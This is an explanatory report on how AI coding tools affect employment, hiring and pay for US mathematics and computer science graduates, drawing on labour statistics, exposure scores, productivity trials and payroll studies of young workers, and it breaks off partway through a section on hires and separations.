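# How AI Automation of Coding and Research Affects the Jobs and Pay of Mathematics and Computer Science Graduates

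## Who mathematics and computer science graduates are and how their job market is measured

Mathematics and computer science degrees have long led to work in software, finance, data analysis and teaching. AI systems can now write software and prove theorems, which is much of what these students learn to do. Economists have therefore begun to ask whether employers want fewer such graduates or will pay them less and, if so, who keeps the savings. Students about to graduate who won't work at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) want to know what job offers and salary their degree will bring. Most of the detailed data on these questions come from the United States.

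### Where the graduates work

The two degrees lead to rather different careers. The table gives 2023 figures for employed people whose bachelor's degree was in each field. The figures come from *Field of degree* (2025), a set of profiles by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | Computer and information technology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | 2,991,550 | 1,013,150 |
| Median annual wage | $100,000 | $86,000 |
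| Share with an advanced degree | 30% | 50% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 47% | 24% |
| Management | 16% | 15% |
| Business and financial operations | 8% | 11% |
| Education and libraries | 4% | 18% |
| Sales | 4% | 5% |
| Other | 22% | 26% |

Software development is the most common job for both groups, but it employs 24 per cent of computing graduates and only 8 per cent of mathematics graduates. After software, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists data science and secondary school teaching for mathematics graduates, at 6 per cent each, then elementary teaching at 4 per cent, and actuaries and accountants at 2 per cent each. It lists another 6 per cent as college teachers of "health specialties". That category probably covers college teachers of every subject, since Data USA's *Mathematics & Statistics* profile puts postsecondary teachers among the three most common occupations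 for these graduates.

Very few mathematics graduates have the job title of mathematician. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 34,600 mathematicians and statisticians in 2024, equal to at most about 3 per cent of people with mathematics degrees. These jobs typically require at least a master's, and the bureau projects about 2,200 openings a year. So a change that affected only programming would hit computer science graduates hard but leave most mathematics graduates' jobs much as they were. A change in mathematical research would directly affect a small, highly trained group.

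A second set of figures, *Employment sector of employed college graduates*, from the US National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, sorts graduates by type of employer. It classifies people by their highest degree, so its totals differ from those in the table above. For example, a lawyer with a bachelor's in mathematics is a mathematics graduate in the table but a law graduate here. In 2023, 84 per cent of computer science graduates worked in business, 9 per cent in government and 7 per cent in education. For mathematics and statistics graduates, the shares were 67, 10 and 23 per cent. Of the roughly 180,000 mathematics graduates in education, more worked in schools and two-year colleges than in universities. Universities employed a much larger share of people with doctorates, about 28,000 of the 59,000 in mathematics and 26,000 of the 84,000 in computer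 science.

The companion table, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Employed college graduates*, shows most clearly how widely mathematics graduates spread across occupations. About 47 per cent of them worked in occupations that the Center classes as neither science and engineering nor related to it, compared with 20 per cent of computer science graduates.

The frontier labs employ only a small share of these graduates. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to a registration filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). This matches the pay figures that Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, took from the company's prospectus, which were $1.7 billion for the quarter and $106,920 per employee a month. OpenAI had 4,500 staff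 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). If OpenAI meets that target and everyone at both companies has an American degree in mathematics or computing, they would make up about 0.3 per cent of the four million graduates in the first table. A third lab of OpenAI's size would raise the share to about 0.5 per cent. The true share is lower, because the labs also employ lawyers, salespeople and people who studied abroad.

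### Fewer jobs, lower pay and concentrated gains

People who worry about AI's effect on technical work may be thinking of fewer jobs, lower pay for the same job, or gains that go to only a few people. Each can happen without the others.

Suppose a company employs 100 programmers at $100,000 a year each. It sells $15 million of software a year and has no other costs, so its owners keep $5 million. AI then allows 80 programmers to do the work of 100, and the company dismisses 20 and pays the rest the same as before. Its rivals have the same tools and cut their prices, so it has to pass the $2 million saving on to customers. The company has a fifth fewer jobs, but the remaining programmers' pay and the owners' profit are unchanged.

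Now suppose that AI makes the work easier, so that many more people can do it. The company still employs 100 programmers but can fill the posts at $80,000, a fifth less than before. Competition again leads it to pass the saving on to customers.

Or the programmers may keep their jobs and salaries while AI helps them produce more. Sales rise to $18 million and the owners take the extra $3 million. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, then falls from 67 per cent to 56 per cent.

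The three may well happen together, and they are easy to misread in the data. When the mix of workers is changing, average pay is a poor guide to what happens to any one worker. Suppose the 100 programmers are 80 veterans earning $110,000 and 20 beginners earning $60,000, for an average of $100,000. If the company stops employing beginners, the average rises to $110,000 even though nobody gets a raise, and a student who looked only at average salaries would mistake this for good news.

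Many studies report a relative decline in employment, meaning a fall compared with another group, which does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. If employment of young programmers grows by 2 per cent while employment of other young workers grows by 10 per cent, the programmers have had a relative decline of about 7 per cent, although more of them have jobs than before.

### Unemployment and underemployment

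Under the official American definition, people are unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it during the past four weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. A graduate who gives up looking, or goes back to university because no offers came, leaves the labour force and is no longer counted in the rate. A graduate who takes a job in a café stays in the labour force but counts as employed.

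The New York Fed, the New York arm of the US central bank, counts graduates as underemployed if they work in a job that typically does not require a college degree, such as serving in a café. Its economists identify these jobs using a questionnaire about educational requirements in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. If 100 graduates are in the labour force, and 6 have no job and 30 work in jobs that do not require a degree, the unemployment rate is 6 per cent. The underemployment rate is 32 per cent, because it is calculated as a share of the 94 graduates with jobs.

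This measure of underemployment does not depend on pay or on whether graduates use what they studied. A well-paid sales agent may count as underemployed, while a badly paid programmer does not. A mathematics graduate who becomes an accountant does not count as underemployed either.

Age limits also vary by source. The New York Fed defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Some of the best-known work on AI covers employees aged 22 to 25 in particular occupations, whatever their education, so a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

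### How researchers score exposure to AI

Economists usually look for effects of AI by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure, which is a numerical estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or speed up.

The most widely used scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. O*NET breaks each occupation into tasks, such as testing a program or advising a client. Human raters and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without reducing quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score, which the paper labels β (beta), is essentially the average of its task scores. A job with four equally weighted tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 2.5 divided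 by 4, or about 0.63.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records, uses the GPT-4 version of these ratings to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers are in the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the study's figures, gives every occupation the same weight regardless of how many people work in it, so the groups differ greatly in size. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38.3 per cent of the workers in the sample, and the least exposed fifth 6.4 per cent.

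The other approach is based on how people use AI. Anthropic's researchers match conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks and calculate each task's share of all use. They also separate automating use (which Anthropic calls "automative"), in which the user hands the whole task to the system, from complementary use ("augmentative"), in which a person keeps doing the task with the system's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the data Anthropic released in March 2025 for their main results. Those data cover only the consumer application, while later releases add use by companies and developers who connect their own software to Claude.

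Both kinds of score have serious limits. The task ratings describe what AI could do, but an employer may leave an automatable task with a person for years, out of caution or because reorganising the work costs too much. The ratings also become outdated, since a judgement about GPT-4's generation of models may be wrong for later ones. The Claude data are closer to actual practice, but they cover one company's users and measure how much people use the model, not hours saved or jobs cut. They also count a student's request for help with a programming exercise towards the apparent exposure of programmers.

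Neither score indicates whether employment should rise or fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that when workers become more productive, their employment can go either way, depending on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. Each score also applies to a whole occupation, so a beginner and a developer with twenty years' experience get the same number even if they do quite different tasks. Degrees have no scores of their own. Averaging the scores of the jobs that mathematics graduates hold would combine software developers, actuaries and primary school teachers, and the result would describe almost none of them.

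### The main sources of data

No official US source provides monthly data on degree subject, occupation and age for a large sample of workers, so researchers have to choose which of these features to give up.

**ADP payroll records.** ADP runs payrolls for firms that together employ over 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its records on full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. This gives them between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, enough to isolate groups such as software developers aged 22 to 25. The records are recent and show actual pay, but the sample over-represents large firms, manufacturers and occupations exposed to AI. It also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period, so a programmer who leaves a large employer for a start-up disappears from the data. Job titles are missing for roughly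 30 per cent of the sample, and the researchers fill the gaps where they can from the same worker's title in other months.

The Census Bureau compiles the **Quarterly Workforce Indicators** from the wage reports that employers file for state unemployment insurance. They cover nearly all private-sector jobs and count hires separately from departures, which helps show whether firms are dismissing people or just not hiring. But they don't record workers' occupations, so researchers have to assign AI exposure to whole industries, and a programmer at a hospital counts as a health worker. The figures also come out several months late.

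Official unemployment rates come from the **Current Population Survey**, a monthly survey of roughly 60,000 households. It represents the whole population, including people without jobs, whom payroll records miss. Its interviewers do not routinely ask what subject a graduate studied, and its samples of narrow groups are small. If it includes 200 people of a given age and occupation, and 12 of them are unemployed, the estimated rate is 6 per cent, with a usual margin of error that runs from about 3 to 9 per cent. A jump in such a small group's rate from one month to the next is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

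The **American Community Survey** is a much larger Census Bureau survey that does ask for the field of a person's bachelor's degree. The New York Fed uses it for its table of outcomes by college major. The survey's results are slower to arrive, since they are annual and appear the year after the interviews. The New York Fed's table covers only the latest year, so finding a trend for mathematics requires earlier editions of the table or the survey itself.

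**Job postings.** Advertisements appear daily and often list the skills an employer wants, so they can show a change in hiring plans before it affects payrolls. But they record intentions rather than hires. One advertisement may represent ten vacancies or none, and some jobs go to people the employer already knows. AI may also have made postings a less reliable measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Emma Wiles and John Horton suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less likely to fill.

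## How cheaper code changes the demand for programmers

AI lets a team write a program in fewer hours, so the program costs less to make. If the maker passes on some of the saving, the price falls and customers buy more software. A dentist who would not pay $50,000 for a custom booking system may well order one at $25,000. Each program takes fewer programmers, but customers want more programs, so total employment can rise or fall.

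### The demand formula

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that AI cuts the labour needed for a unit of software to a fraction *a* of its old level, that the price falls to the same fraction, and that ε is the same at every price. Sales then grow by the factor a^(−ε). Since each unit takes only *a* times as much labour as before, employment changes by the factor

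a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε)

If ε is 1, customers spend the same total amount on software as before, and that money pays for the same number of programmers. Total spending and employment both fall if ε is below 1 and rise if it is above 1.

In practice, the price may fall by less than the labour per unit, because AI tools cost money and a company with weak competitors can keep part of the saving as profit. If the price falls to a fraction *p* of its original level, employment changes by the factor a × p^(−ε) instead. The table shows how a workforce of 100 programmers changes when AI halves the labour per unit (a = 0.5).

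| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Programmers if the price falls to 0.5 | Programmers if the price falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 85 |
| 2 | 200 | 102 |

When the price falls only to 0.7, an elasticity of 1.5 is too low to prevent job losses. Customers buy 71 per cent more software, but employment drops by about 15 per cent. The elasticity needed to keep all 100 programmers in work rises from 1 to about 1.94. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much of the saving reaches customers, as well as on how elastic demand is.

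The formula holds constant several things that would change in practice. It keeps programmers' pay fixed, although lower pay might save some jobs when demand for programmers falls. It uses a single value of ε, although a company that already has all the software its staff can use won't buy more at any price. It also ignores growth in demand from causes other than cheaper code, such as new kinds of devices.

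Another assumption is that programmers write the extra software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers customers who build their own programs with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision. An accountant who makes her own invoicing tool adds to the supply of software without adding a programming job. It is hard to tell how common this is. Other researchers have measured weaker demand for freelance work that is easy to automate, but, as the paper points out, that work may have disappeared or gone to a different supplier rather than to the customers themselves. The paper recommends measuring whether people keep using and maintaining their home-made programs, as well as counting new projects.

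### Is demand for software elastic?

Economists have no agreed value of ε for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a "rebound effect", in which lower costs make it worth building applications that nobody would have paid for before. But the paper leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand will grow more than proportionally, which would mean an ε above 1. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto also say it is unclear in advance whether demand for coding is elastic. They consider elastic demand more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

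Software became cheaper for decades while the number of people writing it grew. This is consistent with an elasticity above 1, but also with a lower elasticity if the internet and smartphones made people want more software regardless of its price. If the second explanation is right, cheaper code from AI may not create more jobs for graduates unless something else also raises demand for software.

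*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides a more recent test by tracking new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and slightly in Google Play, but has hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

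This is evidence against unlimited consumer demand for apps, but the new apps may also be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Many apps are free, so their use is weak evidence of how buyers respond to price. App stores also leave out most business software. The computer systems design industry is the largest employer of software developers, with 29 per cent of the jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. It does much of its work on contract for other organisations, which may respond to lower prices quite differently from consumers. For example, a hospital may have waited ten years for a better records system.

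### How much labour AI saves

Researchers have made more progress in measuring *a*, the labour still needed per unit of software, but its value changes with each generation of tools. Early assistants worked like autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines as a person typed. In field experiments that Demirer and colleagues cite, these tools raised productivity by about 26 per cent.

In the best-known trial, however, experienced developers took about a fifth longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to save them time (METR, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025. It asked 16 developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks.

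METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 it warned that the data were unreliable because more and more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. In its announcement, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR said that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

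The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25 per cent. These estimates have the same bias as the trial, so they probably understate what a willing user gained.

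Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem of unwilling volunteers by studying the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately, which would make a same-year comparison less reliable. They also matched people on how active they had been over the previous 12 weeks and checked that adopting ordinary coding tools did not produce the same jump. The study was not a randomised trial, though, and some people may have adopted AI just as they were starting a big project.

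The size of the effect depends greatly on how output is measured. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests (changes proposed for others to review), and they worked on 1.5 times as many projects. But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install.

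The estimated effect on jobs depends on whether output is measured in releases or commits. If developers' hours and the size of releases stayed the same, labour per release fell to 1/1.3, or 0.77, of its old level, and labour per commit fell to 0.36. If the price falls in line with labour and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, jobs fall by 12 per cent based on releases and 40 per cent based on commits. With an elasticity of 1.5, they rise by 14 and 67 per cent. Releases are the better guide because customers buy working software, and by that measure the effect so far is moderate whether jobs rise or fall.

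TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, measures productivity as the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. It describes preliminary signs that this productivity has been growing faster since 2022, and cites case studies with gains of 30 per cent, 50 per cent or more. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* includes a calculator in which eight times as much code makes an AI researcher about 2.8 times as productive. That result depends on the assumed eightfold rise, but it also shows why counting lines of code exaggerates the gain.

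### Bottlenecks

Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* why so much of the gain disappears before release: a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings, coordinate with teammates and wait for colleagues to review the code.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, estimated how much of a developer's job is coding. They used a language model to analyse LinkedIn users' descriptions of jobs they began between 2018 and 2022. On average, writing, testing, explaining and correcting code made up 47 per cent of the duties that software engineers described, compared with 33 per cent for data engineers and 15 per cent for cybersecurity engineers.

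Suppose that software engineers also spend 47 per cent of their time on coding, a share that Raymond and Dillon did not measure. If AI doubles the speed of coding and nothing else changes, a project needs 53 + 23.5 = 76.5 per cent of the labour it needed before. That is close to the 77 per cent implied by the release figures, though the match may be luck. If coding took no time, the project would still need 53 per cent.

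Economists have a stronger version of this argument, often called the O-ring theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When a product works only if every stage goes right, more output at one stage is worth little unless the other stages also produce more. Demirer and colleagues model software this way, with developers turning lines of code into files, then commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage adds further work by people or AI.

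How much of a gain passes from one stage to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily more material from the previous stage can replace work at this one. A high σ would mean that a flood of code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. The researchers estimate a σ of only 0.25. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

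[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly the next stage initially depends on what it receives. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by 26 per cent.

When AI writes more of the code, the remaining human work can become more valuable. A team might receive 10 pull requests a week and have just enough time to review them. If AI raises the number to 25, 15 wait in a queue. Another reviewer would then let the team ship far more software, so the company has a reason to hire one or pay an existing one to stay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for labour fell for tasks with higher AI exposure between 2010 and 2023. In its model,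 though, demand for an occupation falls less if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others.

People still do much of this work, even at companies where AI writes most of the code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Agents do less outside the frontier labs. GitHub's October figures, cited in Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), show agents involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

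The protection lasts only while some later stage needs people. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, fully automating one stage brings only a limited gain if later stages need people. When AI can also review and release software reliably, that limit disappears and employers no longer have a reason to hire reviewers. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to deal with bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their study. At Google DeepMind, roughly 12 per cent of code changes already needed no human.

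An individual programmer could lose the protection much sooner. A bottleneck makes a task valuable, but employers don't have to pay much for it if thousands of other people can do it. And if customers don't want the extra software, clearing the queue of pull requests brings in no money.

### Which tasks AI takes and what happens to pay

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) offer a theory in which pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. In their theory, a job is a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise, and only people who can do the hardest tasks can hold the job.

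If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on hard ones, so the job requires more expertise on average. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) explains that less expert workers then drop out, and the expertise of those who stay becomes more valuable. Pay therefore rises. If a machine takes over the hard tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work and compete for it, which tends to lower pay even though each worker produces more.

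MIT (2026) lecture slides on the theory compare two occupations that each lose a quarter of their tasks to automation. Productivity rises in both, but the effects on jobs and pay depend on which tasks are lost. If the tasks required expertise, employment rises and pay stays the same or falls. If they did not, pay rises and employment stays the same or falls. Counting automated tasks, as exposure scores do, is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to a graduate's pay.

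Autor and Thompson use two kinds of clerk as examples. Accounting clerks lost routine work such as recording transactions and kept the harder job of finding out why the accounts did not match. Their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding work, such as computing prices, and their pay fell while their numbers rose. MIT's summary of the paper reports the same pattern across occupations and explains why automating routine work has often raised pay in the occupations where it cut employment.

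Whether coding agents remove expert or inexpert tasks depends on the job. For a senior engineer who designs systems and decides which risks are acceptable, writing routine code is the easier part of the work. If an agent takes it over, the remaining job is more demanding, which in this theory means higher pay and fewer posts. Raymond and Dillon found some signs of this in large companies that had the chance to adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, earlier than others. Three to four quarters later, people newly hired as experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years of potential work experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The number of such hires did not change.

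The agent takes over the most expert part of the job for people who mainly turn finished designs into code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies people who mainly write, modify and test code as computer programmers, separately from software developers, who also analyse what users need and design the system. Median pay in 2025 was $100,390 for programmers and $135,980 for developers. The bureau expects the number of programmers to fall by 7.3 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes official figures. The theory that automating expert tasks opens a job to more people fits this case only partly, because easier entry is little help if hardly any tasks are left.

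People who aren't programmers may gain the most access to programming. A biologist who understands her data but never learned to program can now have an AI agent write the code for her analysis. She competes, in a small way, with the programmer her laboratory would otherwise have hired, and the ability to write code becomes less scarce.

The evidence on pay is unclear so far. Crane and Soto find no break in the average wages of American coders around 2022 and conclude that the main effect has been on how many coders firms employ. They add that a shift towards older and more experienced workers may be hiding a fall in pay. For established engineers in large companies, the evidence fits a loss of inexpert tasks better than a loss of expert ones. That could change quickly, because AI developers most want to automate the expert tasks of design and review next.

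### Employment, hiring and job postings

American employment of coders is still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Crane and Soto define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, web developers and database administrators. These occupations made up about 3.7 per cent of all jobs in 2022. Using the Current Population Survey, Crane and Soto found that coder employment grew by almost 5 per cent a year before the release and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, such as software publishing, coder employment stopped growing.

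Some of those industries slowed down for reasons that affected all their staff. To account for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if coder employment in each industry had changed at the same rate as its other employment. Compared with that estimate, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not say that AI destroyed that many jobs, since many would-be coders would have found work in other occupations. Their result also depends on which occupations count as coding. When they used broader or narrower definitions, coder growth usually still slowed, but about half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

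The calculation also leaves out the effect of company growth, which is part of the demand formula. If cheaper code lets a software company expand and hire more salespeople, the estimate of how many coders it "should" have also rises, so the company could employ more coders than before and still appear to have a shortfall. The same method shows a large loss of bank teller jobs after cash machines arrived, although the total number of tellers stayed roughly flat. The 3 points a year are therefore better evidence of a fall in the number of coders companies need relative to other staff than of a fall in the total number of coders due to cheaper code.

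Raymond and Dillon come closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 5,414 firms that already paid for GitHub's code storage and together employed 38 per cent of American programmers. When Copilot for companies went on sale in January 2023, each firm already had a regular date for reviewing its GitHub contract, which was a convenient time to buy the new product. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. Because the review dates were unrelated to firms' plans for using AI, a difference in hiring between the two groups is likely to come from Copilot.

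After 12 months, the firms that had reached their review were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers. Only about a fifth of them had adopted Copilot because of the review, so if Copilot caused the whole difference, its effect on those firms must be considerably larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that effect at 29 per cent fewer technical hires a quarter, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent. The decline came mainly from junior jobs that involve a lot of coding.

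Hiring seems to have fallen because firms wanted fewer people, rather than because they struggled to find the right ones. Firms posted 14 per cent fewer technical vacancies and did not take noticeably longer to fill them. A general hiring freeze is also an unlikely explanation, because firms did not hire fewer accountants after the reviews.

The firms did not dismiss more people, and their total technical workforce barely changed. The average firm had 823 technical employees, and the 7.6 per cent drop in hiring meant about 16 fewer hires a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that companies have good reasons to hire fewer people instead of dismissing staff. Experienced staff have tacit knowledge, gained by practice and hard to write down, which helps them use AI well. Dismissing them is expensive, and a company can shrink just as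 much by waiting a few years for people to leave voluntarily.

Raymond and Dillon divide the effect on a group of workers into three parts: a firm may take on more software projects, move tasks from one group to another, or finish the same task in less time. They observe only the net result, so they can't estimate the elasticity of demand. Hiring fell within a year, so any new projects that Copilot made worthwhile did not create enough work to keep it at its old level. However, displaced applicants may have found jobs at smaller firms outside the study, and businesses often need more than a year to plan and start new projects. Managers may also have cut hiring because they expected AI to save labour, before it had saved any.

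Job postings for software developers have begun to recover. On the job site Indeed, they rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025 and October 2026, while postings in general fell by 7 per cent, Tech Times UK reports. Developer postings were still about 27.5 per cent below their level before the pandemic. Senior positions accounted for 71 per cent of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026, and positions with AI in the title for 37 per cent, with some overlap. The recovery shows that companies still want people to build software even as AI agents improve, but it helps new graduates less because they don't qualify for the senior positions that make up most of the growth.

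### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects growth to continue at about this slower pace. It counted 1,717,800 jobs for software developers in 2025 and projects 1,892,600 in 2035, an increase of 10 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year. It expects jobs for software testers to increase by 6 per cent over the same period. It projects 106,100 openings a year for the two occupations together, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. It attributes the growth partly to AI, robotics, security and the growing number of products that contain software.

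The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *Employment Projections* (2026) put projected job growth at 3.5 per cent across all occupations, 7.3 per cent in computer and mathematical occupations, and 34.6 per cent among data scientists, a common job for mathematics graduates.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its growth projections for developers. It projected growth of 17.9 per cent for the decade from 2023, and O*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives its next projection, for the decade from 2024, as 16 per cent. The projection for web developers fell from 9 per cent in the 2023 edition to 3.8 per cent in the latest one. Web developers are also among the 206 occupations with the highest AI exposure in a new classification released with the bureau's projections, according to TechInformed.

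The bureau projects ten per cent growth by extending past relationships between technology, output and employment. It adjusts for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting effect, and it says it has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another. The bureau warns in its technical note that if technology advances much faster than in the past, these methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

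## Fewer entry-level hires in jobs exposed to AI

The number of American developers is rising slowly, but employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for many of the jobs that AI can do or speed up. The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, revised in August 2026 to include data up to June. They compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

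### The 19 per cent shortfall

The study found no sign of general job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment rose in every age group above 25, with an 11 per cent rise among workers aged 35 to 40, but fell by about 2 per cent among 22 to 25 year olds.

That small fall is the net result of two larger changes. Employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

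The 19 per cent is therefore a relative decline, and the actual loss of jobs is 11 per cent. The relative decline was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown since then. Earlier versions of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave headline figures of 13 per cent and then, in November 2025, 16 per cent. Those two figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for events at each firm, so comparing them with the new 19 per cent exaggerates how fast the decline has grown.

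Mathematics and computer science graduates take jobs in both the more exposed and the less exposed occupations. Software developers, computer programmers, systems analysts and accountants are in the most exposed fifth, and financial analysts are in the next. School teachers are in the middle fifth, which counts as less exposed. Young people's employment grew in the group of occupations that includes teaching and shrank in the group that includes software and accounting.

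The most exposed fifth also includes receptionists and customer service staff, so the 19 per cent figure is not specific to programmers. The study's appendix charts software developers' employment by age, and in the first version, from August 2025, employment of those aged 22 to 25 was almost 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak. In October 2026, Tech Times UK also reported a 20 per cent fall in young developers' employment. Software jobs alone do not explain the wider result, because the estimate for the most exposed fifth hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations.

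### The comparison with experienced workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Among 22 to 25 year olds, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Among 26 to 30 year olds, it was about 5 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. In every older group, growth was nearly the same in both fifths or slightly higher in the most exposed fifth.

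This difference by age is useful evidence because many other possible causes would affect workers of all ages in an occupation. If customers wanted less software, firms would need fewer 45-year-old developers as well as fewer 23-year-old ones. The comparison is not decisive, though, because a firm short of work often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and a hiring freeze mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job.

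A more demanding test compares changes in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm over the same months, so a bad year for the whole firm cannot produce the result. For 22- to 25-year-olds, it shows a fall of about 7 per cent in the most exposed fifth of jobs and 11 per cent in the next fifth.

These within-firm estimates are less robust than the simple comparison. The first version of the study included only firms that regularly hired enough young workers, and reported a fall of about 11 per cent in the most exposed fifth. With the same rules and improved data, the estimated fall is about 5 per cent and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next fifth is about 12 per cent and remains significant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the within-firm results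 have become more sensitive to choices such as which firms to include. The evidence that young people's employment fell behind in exposed jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual firms shifted away from young workers, particularly in the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers.

### Fewer hires, without more departures

A firm's young workforce can shrink because more people leave or fewer join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a firm's payroll includes a worker who was not on it the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. Separations include both resignations and dismissals. They total hires and separations separately over a year and divide each by the size of the group a year earlier.

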